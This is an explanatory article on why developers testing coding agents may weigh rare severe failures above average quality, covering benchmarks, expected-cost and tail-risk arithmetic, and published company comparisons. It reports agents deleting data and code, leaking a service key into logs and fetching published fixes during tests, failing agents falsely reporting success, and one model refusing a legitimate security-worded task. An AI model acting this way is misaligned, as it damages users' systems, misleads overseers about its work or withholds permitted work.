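# Why developers comparing coding models may weigh rare severe failures above average quality

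## What developers compare when they test coding models

Coding models are large language models that people use to write and change software. Developers choosing between them often give two or more the same piece of their own work and compare the results. Some do this without knowing which model produced which result. Some also count the errors each model made along the way and the repairs it left for them to do. Many then prefer the model whose failures are less severe to the one that does better on typical tasks. Whether this is sensible depends on how much damage a bad failure does, how often it happens, and whether a few tests could have revealed it.

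### One run, from request to "done"

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs tools to change a software project. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It uses these tools in a loop until it marks the task as done. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a developer's request. Software on the developer's machine puts the request into a longer prompt with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may write to. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to read, edit, search or execute something. For example, a tool call to read a project's README file names the tool (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`)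 and the folder to run it in. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code, when asked to "fix the failing tests", might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Bigger jobs take far longer. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 change requests that engineers had written for large codebases. If each reply from the model counts as one step, the median run took 33 steps with one model and 166 with another.

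The run stops because the model has written a closing message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop itself doesn't check whether the file is any good. Whether or not the agent ran tests first, the developer still has to find out if the work is usable.

### Model and harness

The harness is the software around the model, such as Claude Code or Codex. Some researchers call it a "scaffold". It supplies the tools and instructions, runs the model in a loop, and determines what to drop when the conversation grows too long. A developer who compares Claude Code running an Anthropic model with Codex running an OpenAI model is changing both the model and the harness, so the comparison measures each model and harness together.

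How much the harness matters is in dispute. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another on the same benchmark. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model reads). In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how a harness shortened old tool output and reacted to stalled work, and the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. However, that test limited the model to a very small memory window, where such changes should help most.

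In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run flipped a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%. Much of what looks like a harness effect may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

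There were exceptions in both directions. The OpenCode harness lowered one model's score by 8 to 9 points, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, but with another model it scored 14 points higher than a rival harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from published benchmark results. In one fit, 68% of the variation in ability was due to the model, 24% to the harness and 7% to the particular pairing. These estimates are very uncertain, with an interval for the harness of 2% to 39%. It therefore makes sense for developers to hold the harness fixed when comparing models, and to test whole products when choosing which to use.

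### The steps of a head-to-head comparison

In a head-to-head comparison, developers give two or more models the same tasks from the same starting point and compare the results. Keeping the tasks and starting point the same takes some care, as does comparing the results.

**The same repository state.** Most projects keep their history in git, which stores each saved version as a "commit". The developer who blogs as ezyang recommends, in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, noting the commit when making a request, then checking out that commit and repeating the request when a new model comes out. By then, the real fix may exist somewhere the agent can read it. Liu and Han threw out their early runs because 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub. Anyone replaying an old task should remove the later commits from the copy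 and, if the project is public, also cut off the network.

For a fair test, each model needs the same request, with the same wording, instruction files and extensions, as Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) advises. Giving only one model a hint halfway through spoils the comparison.

**Separate workspaces.** If two agents work in one folder, the second sees the first one's edits. Git worktrees are separate folders for separate branches of a project, and Anthropic's guide suggests them for running sessions in parallel. But worktrees separate little besides files. They share one git history, so an agent can in principle read what the other has committed, and both may be using the same test database. Giving each agent a fresh clone with its own database is safer.

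Developers run the tests, read the changes and decide which result to keep. Some also count tool-calling errors, such as calls to a tool that does not exist, and note how much rework a change needs before it is usable.

Microsoft's guide suggests starting with five to ten everyday tasks that some models fail and others complete. ezyang's rule is to keep only tasks that a leading model has already failed. The resulting collection is interesting but biased. If the failed model is the one the developer uses now, any new model starts with an advantage, because each task was chosen after a bad run by the current model.

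*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about how they informally test AI models. Of those who answered, 73.5% try tasks from their own work and 65.3% compare outputs from different models, but only 38.8% run the same prompt again. Asked what matters most in a response, 91.8% chose correctness and 20.4% chose stability or consistency. The sample was small and came from social media, and the survey covered more than coding. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that testers care most about rare failures, since somebody who runs each task once has little chance of seeing one.

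### What an average hides

Suppose two models each attempt the same task five times, and the developer scores every run out of 100.

| | Five runs | Mean | Median | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95, 95, 95, 95, 10 | 78 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| Model B | 80, 78, 76, 79, 77 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 76 |

The two models have the same mean score. Model A's median is 17 points higher and its best run also beats model B's best, but its worst run scores 66 points below model B's worst. A developer who tried each model once would have had a four-in-five chance of seeing model A score 95 and being impressed.

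Which column should count depends on how the developer works. A developer who can run five attempts and recognise the good one will hardly notice the score of 10. One who starts a single run and leaves it unattended might. Microsoft's guide supports the second developer's concern, calling a model that scores 90% and then 60% "harder to build on" than one that scores a steady 75%, although the mean is the same.

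The pattern turns up in real data, in milder form. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to be statistically significant. When they counted only each model's best run per task, the scores became 80.9% and 71.4%. GPT-6 Astra gained less because its runs differed less from one another. (Researchers usually express the contrast as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.)

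People often slide from "worst run" to "worst case", and that phrase covers three different things.

One measure is the lowest score seen, which is 10 in the table. It depends on the scoring rule as much as on the damage. In the benchmark that Vrdoljak and colleagues built, a run that leaves the repository untouched scores zero. On some tasks, a run that tampers with the project's own tests also scores zero, because the graders contain gates, which are rules that give zero to any run that breaks a set condition. The two runs get the same score even though leaving the code alone wastes an hour, while tampering with the tests could let a fault through unnoticed.

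Developers can also compare the most damaging outcome seen, which need not come from the run with the lowest score. Model A's run that scored 10 might have produced code that does not compile, which the developer deletes within a minute. But a run that scored 95 might have produced code with a small error that no test covers and that corrupts customer records for a month.

The worst possible outcome may not appear in any test run, and it depends heavily on what the agent can reach. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edit. According to Anthropic's guide, actions on databases, outside services and live deployments have no such snapshot. An agent with the password to a production database can do far more harm than the same agent in a sealed copy of the project, even if the two look identical in five test runs. Changing the model may make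 a disaster less likely without making it smaller, whereas taking away the password limits the damage. The lowest score in a table is a poor substitute for an estimate of expected harm, which accounts for both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is.

### Why public benchmarks do not settle the choice

Developers test models themselves partly because leaderboard benchmarks may not resemble their work. According to Microsoft's guide, the usual benchmarks use popular open-source projects, while a company's developers work with private libraries, in-house conventions and their own instruction files. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86.4% of those who answered had encountered a model that felt much better or worse than its scores suggested.

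The other reason is that the benchmarks turned out to have serious faults. The best-known benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its change. The change passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the tests that passed before still pass.

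In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had put together itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem, for example, could only be passed by a change containing a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8% the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description. The audit covered only hard problems, so the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI also found that every leading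 model it tested could reproduce some of the official fixes or problem texts from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, and by July had audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline, with a final check by a researcher, flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults could raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

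OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so checks by others are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Roughly half of those had defects in the grading setup rather than in the task itself. The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the strongest systems "are not capability differences".

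Newer benchmarks also rank models differently. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that four leading models score within 0.9 points of each other on the DeepSWE benchmark but span 34.8 points on the team's own tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third on one benchmark and sixth on the other. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, harness and scoring, so both rankings may be right. Developers whose work resembles neither set of tasks have little evidence beyond their own tests.

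## When a rare severe failure should outweigh average quality

The case for picking the model that fails less badly rests on three premises. Failures differ so much in cost that one severe failure can wipe out the time saved on hundreds of good runs. Some of the damage is permanent. And developers cannot tell in advance which run will go wrong, so they cannot use the better model for the safe runs and avoid it for the rest. (A severe failure is a run that costs far more than redoing the task would, for example because it loses data or leaves a hidden fault in production.)

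### Expected cost

Take an invented example. Model A's changes usually need 10 minutes of rework and model B's need 16. Model A fails severely in 0.5% of tasks and model B in 0.1%. Each severe failure costs 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. The expected cost of a task is the sum of the possible costs, each multiplied by its probability:

- Model A: 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 2,400 = about 22 minutes
- Model B: 0.999 × 16 + 0.001 × 2,400 = about 18.4 minutes

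B is the better choice, even though its ordinary work takes six minutes longer per task to repair. Over 100 tasks, choosing A saves about ten hours of ordinary rework but adds an expected 16 hours of dealing with severe failures.

The result depends heavily on the 40 hours lost to each severe failure. A saves about 6 minutes per task but fails severely on an additional 0.4% of tasks, so the two models are level when a severe failure takes about 25 hours to recover from (6 minutes ÷ 0.004). If it takes less than that, A is the better choice.

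This is still an average, but of time lost rather than quality. On a 100-point quality scale, a run that destroys a database can lose at most 100 points, about as many as a run that produces nothing useful. Measured in minutes, it can lose 240 times as much as an ordinary run. Developers who count all the time lost to failures therefore have reason to prefer B even if they aren't especially cautious.

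The risk also builds up with use. The chance of finishing 100 tasks without a severe failure is 0.995^100, or 61%, for A and 0.999^100, or 90%, for B. Over 1,000 tasks the figures are 0.7% and 37%. (This assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. A shared cause, such as a bad instruction file, would bunch them together.)

The 61% also means that personal experience can mislead. Most developers who use A for 100 tasks will see no severe failure and will save about ten hours compared with B. They can truthfully report that A served them better, even though the other 39% will have at least one severe failure.

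### How unequal the costs are

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures that occurred during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these failures 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 1 (trivial matters of style) to 5 (immediate and irreversible harm).

Severe failures happen, and they differ greatly from ordinary ones, but the study doesn't give a failure rate. People report disasters more readily than uneventful runs, and nobody knows how many runs produced the 547 reports. A developer therefore can't use the study to tell a model that fails severely in 0.5% of tasks from one that does so in 0.1%.

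A severe failure also does more harm to some developers than to others. On a hobby project, the worst likely result might be a wasted weekend. That is less than the break-even point of 25 hours between the two models, so A is the better choice for the hobbyist.

### How much damage is permanent

Data loss is common among the reported failures. Al Hasan and Biswas found it in 170 of their 547 cases. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of incidents with AI agents, includes 72 that happened in real use. Data loss was the most common harm among these, occurring in 32.

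Lost data isn't always gone for good, though, and whether damage is permanent is a separate question from how large it is. Al Hasan and Biswas's examples for their top grade include an agent that deleted 3,000 lines of working code and one that wasted $2,400 on cloud services. If the developer had committed the code to git, restoring it would take a minute. The $2,400 may be gone, but a company can absorb a loss of that size.

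An expected-cost calculation needs a figure for every failure, including permanent damage. Forty hours might be a fair figure for losing a customer database that can be rebuilt from old emails and invoices. If nobody can rebuild it, no number of hours is obviously right, and the developer has to pick a figure or find a way of deciding that doesn't need one.

### Whether developers can see a failure coming

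Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied records of 147,002 runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. They trained several kinds of predictor on the early part of each run, then tested whether the predictors could tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. Even after reading the first 20,000 tokens, the predictors scored about 0.50, the same as a coin flip. By that point, the model had already run tests in 88% of the runs in the main dataset.

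Shi and Assunção (2026) explain in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* why such predictors can look better than they are. Their predictors scored about 0.62 when comparing runs across different tasks, but a score based only on how many other models had failed the task reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and model ability, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

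However, some evidence suggests that failures can be predicted. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a small model trained to imitate the agent predicted failure with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's own stated confidence. This may be real progress, but a predictor can also reach such a score by recognising hard tasks.

All three studies concern ordinary failures, in which the agent doesn't solve the task. Some severe failures may be easier to foresee. For example, a command that deletes a database table is visible before it runs, so a harness can ask for permission first, but there is no similar warning of a subtle fault in the code.

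The premise therefore holds fairly well for runs but less well for tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues found that repeated attempts at a task mostly ended the same way, and developers often know which tasks are dangerous because they know what the agent can access. Suppose all severe failures come from the 10% of tasks that touch live data. Then A fails severely on 5% of those tasks and B on 1%, and the expected time per task is about 130 minutes for A and 40 for B. A developer who uses B for those tasks and A for everything else spends an average of about 13 minutes a task, compared with 18.4 when using B throughout.

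This works because the developer is sorting tasks by what could go wrong, and sorting them by which model is more likely to succeed is much less useful. When Shi and Assunção trained a program to pick the most promising of seven models for each task, it solved only 0.41 percentage points more of the tasks than the best single model, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

### Giving the worst tasks extra weight

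Some developers are risk-averse enough that they would prefer B even if its expected loss were somewhat higher. The simplest way to allow for this is to count a severe failure as a larger loss. If losing a week also means missing a deadline, a developer might count the 40 hours as 80. The expected loss then becomes 34 minutes for A and 21 for B.

Another way is to look only at the worst part of the distribution. In finance, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed a method for minimising the average of the losses beyond a cut-off. They note that people usually set the cut-off to isolate the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of outcomes. This average is the conditional value at risk. For a loss L and a worst share s, it is the smallest value, over all possible cut-offs c, of

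c + (average of max(L − c, 0)) / s

For the worst 1% of A's tasks, the best cut-off is 10 minutes, which gives 10 + (0.005 × 2,390) / 0.01 = 1,205 minutes. There is an easier way to see this. Severe failures make up half of A's worst 1%, and ordinary tasks make up the other half, so the average is halfway between 2,400 and 10. For B, only a tenth of the worst 1% are severe failures, and the average is 254 minutes. (The 1999 paper assumes that losses vary smoothly. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the measure to cases like this one, with a few separate outcomes.)

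| Tasks counted | Model A, average cost | Model B, average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Worst 10% | 130 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Worst 1% | 1,205 minutes | 254 minutes |
| Worst 0.1% | 2,400 minutes | 2,400 minutes |

The main argument for averaging the worst cases is that it takes their size into account. The obvious alternative, plain value at risk, is only the time that 99% of tasks do not exceed. It is 10 minutes for A and 16 for B, which favours A, and it would stay the same if a severe failure took up 4,000 hours. *SHARP* (2026) also averages the worst cases, comparing language models' social harms over the worst 5% of prompts.

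However, the choice of share is arbitrary, and it affects the comparison. B has a large lead at 1% but none at 0.1%, where every task counted is a severe failure for both models.

The measure also leaves out everything except the worst cases. If B needed an hour of rework on every ordinary task, the average of its worst 1% would be 294 minutes, still far below A's 1,205. But B would average 62 minutes of rework a task, nearly three times as much as A. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this problem in their investment example by considering only portfolios with a minimum expected return. A developer could likewise set a limit on average rework and, among the models that meet it, choose the one with the lowest average in its worst 1%.

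A further objection is that tail measures assume future losses will follow the same pattern as past ones (a stationary distribution), as *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out for financial markets. That assumption is shaky when companies update their models and developers move on to new kinds of work.

### Looking only at the worst outcome

Under the maximin rule, which goes further still, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) credits the rule to Abraham Wald and lists it among four rules for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities.

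Under maximin, models A and B tie because both have the same worst outcome, a loss of 40 hours. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 16 minutes for B and 10 for A, so A wins. Developers who say they prefer B because "only the worst case matters" are probably mistaken about their own reasons. They care about how often the worst case happens, which maximin leaves out.

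The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against the maximin rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires the dull job, however safe the flight and however good the other job. By the same logic, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to let a very unlikely event settle a decision regardless of its probability. He argues that when maximin does give sensible advice, weighing outcomes by their probability gives much the same advice.

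Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for his principles of justice. Rawls did not recommend it for everyday decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it reasonable when three conditions hold:

- People have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The safe option guarantees a result they can live with, and they care relatively little about doing better.
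- The other options could end in results they could not accept.

Rawls later said the condition about probabilities plays only a minor role. According to the encyclopedia article, maximin is admittedly irrational in most circumstances, particularly when people can recover their losses and choose again.

Developers choosing a coding model may know little about how likely a severe failure is, since 20 test runs are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. But they can usually switch models a week later, and most companies can survive losing 40 hours of work.

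Rawls's conditions fit better when an agent has access to the only copy of a company's records. Losing them could end the business, and giving the agent access may save a few minutes a day. But maximin still doesn't help a developer choose between A and B, because either model could delete the records. A developer who followed it would give neither model access.

### Gates

Under a gate, certain failures disqualify a model however good its other work is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue for something similar in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), where they treat any decline in safety as breaking a hard constraint. They score an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, but leave that score out of their overall reliability average. They write that safety violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon" and that an average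 can hide an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time.

If every severe failure gets the maximum severity, model A scores 0.995 for safety and model B scores 0.999. When safety is averaged with other scores, this difference of 0.004 barely affects the result.

However, part of the problem is the severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues give a high-severity violation a weight of 1 and a low-severity one a weight of 0.25, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. When failures were measured in minutes lost, an ordinary average was enough to pick B. The argument therefore works better against averages that limit how much a disaster can count than against averages in general.

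A stronger reason to use a gate is that some harms are very hard to quantify. Few developers could say how many minutes of rework would be as bad as publishing their customers' medical records. A gate lets them choose a model without making that comparison, and the law or a contract may require a gate anyway.

The objection to gates again comes from Harsanyi. Rawls's theory gave absolute priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi replied that this would require a tiny benefit to one person to override the most important interests of everyone else. Gates have the same flaw near the threshold. Suppose a team rejects any model that fails severely in more than 0.2% of tasks. It would reject a model with a rate of 0.21% that needs one minute of rework, and accept one with a rate of 0.19% that needs an hour. The expected time lost is 6 minutes with the rejected model and 64 minutes with the accepted one.

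A rule that allows no severe failures would exclude both A and B, and probably every human developer too. Safety engineers instead limit how often such failures may occur. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A limit of 0.2% would admit model B but exclude model A.

Benchmarks often apply gates to single runs, scoring a severe failure as zero, and then average the scores. This makes the gate much weaker than it looks. Suppose ordinary runs score 90 for model A and 84 for model B, and severe failures lower the averages to 89.6 and 83.9. A still leads by 5.7 points, even though it fails more often. To protect against rare severe failures, the gate has to apply to the model's failure rate, separately from the average.

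### Review, backups and sandboxes

A natural objection, and often a correct one, is that developers should make failures less damaging instead of choosing a model that has fewer of them.

Suppose someone reviews every change and catches 80% of severe failures before they do harm. With A, severe failures add 12 minutes per task, so review saves 9.6 minutes and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. With B, it saves only 1.9 minutes. Review can also reverse the choice of model. The total is 12.4 minutes per task plus reviewing time for A with review, and 18.4 minutes for B without review, so A with review is the best option if a review takes less than six minutes.

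The 80% figure may be too optimistic. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on known defects, and the best systems caught about a third. At that rate, review saves 4 minutes a task with A and less than one with B, and A with review beats B without it only if reviewing takes under half a minute. Severe failures may be easier or harder to catch than the defects in that benchmark. A reviewer can also seem helpful while missing most defects. In the same study, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects.

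Human reviewers may not do much better than AI reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reading AI-written changes on a screen are badly placed to find the errors and provide "no genuine assurance", and that agents should take over reviewing. But *CR-Bench-v2* concludes that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide which changes to accept. For now, the measured detection rates are a good reason not to rely on AI review alone.

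Review also usually happens after the run, so it can catch a hidden fault in the code but can't bring back a database that the agent deleted while working. If restoring a backup reduces the time lost to a severe failure from 40 hours to 4, the expected loss is about 11 minutes for A and 16 for B, which makes A clearly better. A sandbox, a sealed environment for the agent to work in, can prevent this kind of damage.

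*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes agent failures as "system failures", because the model's behaviour does harm only in combination with passwords, tools and permissions. Limiting those helps whichever model a developer chooses, but some harms, such as a leaked password or customer list, can't be undone by restoring a backup.

The preference for B is therefore strongest where safeguards are weak and nobody is watching. In *New Paper*, a summary of their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say tools can be less reliable if someone reviews their output, which they call a reliability "discount". For unattended, high-stakes work, they think unpredictable failures stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

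### When the best run should decide

Developers who can start several runs, check the results and keep the best one should compare models by their best runs. In the test by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra was much wider on best runs than on average.

Repeated attempts help because much of the outcome is luck. In an example from Shi and Assunção, a model has a 70% chance of solving each task, so at least one of two independent attempts will succeed on 91% of tasks. In data from two older models, they attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs and 53% to task difficulty. In a separate test with seven newer models, handing every failed task to a second model raised the share of solved tasks by 6.91 percentage points.

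That gain assumes that the developer detects every failure, which is difficult. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports five runs by each of four models on 50 tasks. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a confident-looking change in all five runs, and all five were wrong, so choosing the best one would not have helped.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that failing agents tend to stop early and report success. They base their tests on their own reading of the task, so code that follows a misreading still passes. Successful runs more often used an independent check. On a task involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful run by Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance test suite and fixed the bugs it revealed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested its work against only one other implementation.

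The extra runs must also be harmless. Five runs by model A have a 2.5% chance of including at least one severe failure. In a sandbox, the developer can discard the failed run. If all five runs have access to a live database, a severe failure in one can damage the database even if the developer keeps only the best run.

Checking five results for five minutes each also takes 25 minutes, more than the total expected time for a task with either model. Running several attempts makes the most sense when automatic tests can do most of the checking, or when an excellent solution is worth far more than an adequate one.

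## What published team and individual comparisons reward

Very few developers who publish comparisons of coding models reject the one with the better average because its failures do more damage. More would probably do so if practitioners put the worst case first. Most choose based on cost, the share of tasks solved or how easy the code will be to maintain. The clearest statements in favour of the steadier model come from forum comments, which are based on personal experience instead of tests.

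### A zero for unsafe changes

In August 2026, Fullscript published a test with an unusually strict rule about severe failures. One of the company's software services turns patients' lab results into written health interpretations. A plausible but wrong change to that service could make the interpretations less safe or break the data format that another live system relies on.

Fullscript's engineers sorted six months of their own commits by type of work and built 36 tasks in similar proportions, with extra weight on riskier work. Of these, 23 are coding tasks, and the other 13 are code reviews, questions about the codebase and design plans. Much of the coding is routine, but some tasks contain a trap, such as an interface that a reasonable-looking change can miss.

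Each coding task has tests hidden from the model. Fullscript checked that they fail on the original code and pass with the real fix. A task counts as solved if the hidden tests pass and no other check fails. Each attempt also gets a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the work would already be done if an engineer took over. A change that edits the right file and passes half the hidden tests earns partial credit because it may leave only twenty minutes of work. But a change that breaks a clinical-safety rule or a data contract (a format that other software depends on) scores zero, even if it passes every test.

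In the first comparison, three Anthropic models each attempted every task once in Claude Code:

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22 of 36 | 89.4 | $3.91 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21 of 36 | 88.6 | $8.92 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 36 | 84.9 | $1.64 |

Fullscript made Sonnet its default, on the principle that "when quality is tied, cost decides". It kept Opus for changes to data formats and contracts, and Haiku for routine, low-stakes work.

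Consistency was a supporting reason. Fullscript describes Sonnet as the most consistent of the three and Opus as the most "bimodal", meaning its results clustered at the good and bad ends. But each model tried each task only once, so this describes how results varied between tasks. A model could do equally well on all 36 tasks when trying each once, and still fail one time in five when repeating any of them.

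It's also unclear how much the zero rule mattered, because Fullscript doesn't say how many attempts it zeroed for each model. The most there could have been can be worked out from the means. Each zero takes away 100 of a model's 3,600 possible points, and Sonnet lost about 382 points in total, so it had at most three zeros. Opus had at most four and Haiku at most five, though all three may have had none.

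A single zero can lower the mean by as much as 2.8 points, more than three times the gap between Sonnet and Opus, so one unsafe change could have decided which of them came first. A developer who cares most about the worst case would want to know the number of zeros before anything else in the table.

**A second configuration.** Fullscript then added models from other companies. They couldn't load "skills", which are add-on packs of instructions and tools, so Fullscript ran the Anthropic models again without them. This time Opus came first with 26 tasks solved and Sonnet second with 24. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 20, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next 15 and Haiku 14. Qwen's total hides a complete failure in one kind of work: it solved none of the five code reviews, while Sonnet solved all five. (Fullscript warns that it had tuned the setup for Claude and that an Anthropic model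 graded the free-text answers.)

Fullscript still recommended Sonnet despite the reversal, because it considered the two models about equally good and Sonnet was cheaper. A test of skill packs on the 23 coding tasks supports the view that the models are about equal. Without any packs, Opus and Sonnet each solved 15 tasks and Haiku solved 14.

In a third test, Fullscript ran Sonnet in Claude Code and in pi, a minimal harness with four tools. Sonnet solved 18 of the 36 tasks in Claude Code and 22 in pi. The full run cost $35.28 in Claude Code and $22.66 in pi, but pi took longer, averaging 6 minutes 38 seconds per task against 4 minutes 1 second. The outcome was the same on 30 tasks, so Sonnet must have solved five of the other six only in pi and one only in Claude Code.

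Fullscript recommends Claude Code to developers who want speed and pi to those who want more tasks solved, but it doesn't compare how many unsafe changes each harness produced.

Across the three tests, Sonnet in Claude Code solved 22, 24 and 18 of the same 36 tasks. The setup differed each time, but that six-task range is much wider than the gap of one or two tasks between Sonnet and Opus. Fullscript says that single runs vary more than the models differ. It was reasonable to choose the cheaper of two models that the test couldn't separate, but the test gives much less support for calling either one safer.

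### Two correct fixes

Gradle, which makes a tool for building software, compared Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and cost didn't decide the result. Some of Gradle's reference pages linked to the Java 21 manual instead of the Java 17 manual. Each model had one attempt to fix the links, Fable in Claude Code and Astra in Codex. A language model acting as judge passed both.

Fable first read the page generator's source code. It built a small separate project to reproduce the bug, then corrected the version in the two places that needed it and wrote a regression test. Astra searched Gradle's code, found a setting that already held the right version and applied it in three lines. It compiled the result and checked a finished page, but wrote no test.

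Astra was cheaper, at $3.54 against $4.34, and faster, at 12 minutes against 14. Gradle's reviewer would nevertheless merge Fable's fix, "no argument", for two main reasons:

- **The regression test.** Faults in generated documentation tend to return without anyone noticing, so reviewers at Gradle would ask for a test before accepting the change.
- **The scope of the fix.** Astra's version applies to every group of source files that the plugin documents, including any that somebody adds later, and has no comment to warn them. Fable's version affects only the two groups that exist now. For the moment, both versions produce the same pages.

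Maintainability was therefore the deciding factor. Both reasons are about what might go wrong later, so they are fairly close to a concern with bad outcomes. But the bad outcome here is a wrong link in a manual, and it would come from a weakness in the code Astra delivered, not from an unusually bad run. With one run each, nobody can tell whether Astra usually leaves out tests or did so only this time. Gradle's reviewer says much the same, and also knew which model had written each fix.

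The objection about scope is debatable. If somebody adds a third group of files to Gradle's documentation, it will probably need to link to Java 17 too, and Astra's version would then save work. The missing test is a better reason to prefer Fable's fix. But the experiment allowed no follow-up requests, and outside it a reviewer could have asked Astra to add a test.

### Rankings by tasks solved, cost and speed

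The larger comparisons mostly rank models by success rate and cost. In August 2026, for example, Kryukov and Petrov (*Agents on Rails*) tested eight models on 21 small tasks in an application that uses Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The Rails Foundation commissioned the work to find out which models write good Rails code and what they cost to use (*Agents on Rails* announcement, 2026). Each model attempted each task three times in the same simple harness, and an attempt succeeded if it passed hidden tests.

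Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs (92%), more than any other model. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73% and was the fastest and cheapest, at 91 cents for all 63 runs. Opus cost 132 times as much. Kryukov and Petrov called GPT-5.6 Sol the best combination of success rate, speed and cost because it succeeded in 84% of its runs at about 52 cents and five minutes a run.

The score is the share of all runs solved, although the three runs per task would also have allowed a ranking by consistency. A model that solves seven of the 21 tasks every time scores 33%, the same as one that solves every task once in three tries. A developer would find the first model much easier to plan around.

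The measure also counts all failures equally, however severe. Claude Fable 5 solved 90% of its runs but refused all three attempts at a task worded like a security report. Without those refusals, it would have led with about 95%. A refusal takes a few minutes of a developer's time and leaves the code unchanged, while a faulty security fix could be deployed with the vulnerability still open. Fable therefore lost first place because of one of the least harmful failures a coding model can have.

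A more serious incident had no effect on the ranking. When Kryukov and Petrov added four models a few days later, they reported that Muse Spark 1.2 began many runs by listing everything in its environment, which copied the team's key for a paid AI service into the logs. The team removed the key before publishing the logs, and Muse kept its score of 76%. Kryukov and Petrov advised assuming that any secret an agent can reach will end up in the logs, which puts the responsibility on whoever sets up the sandbox.

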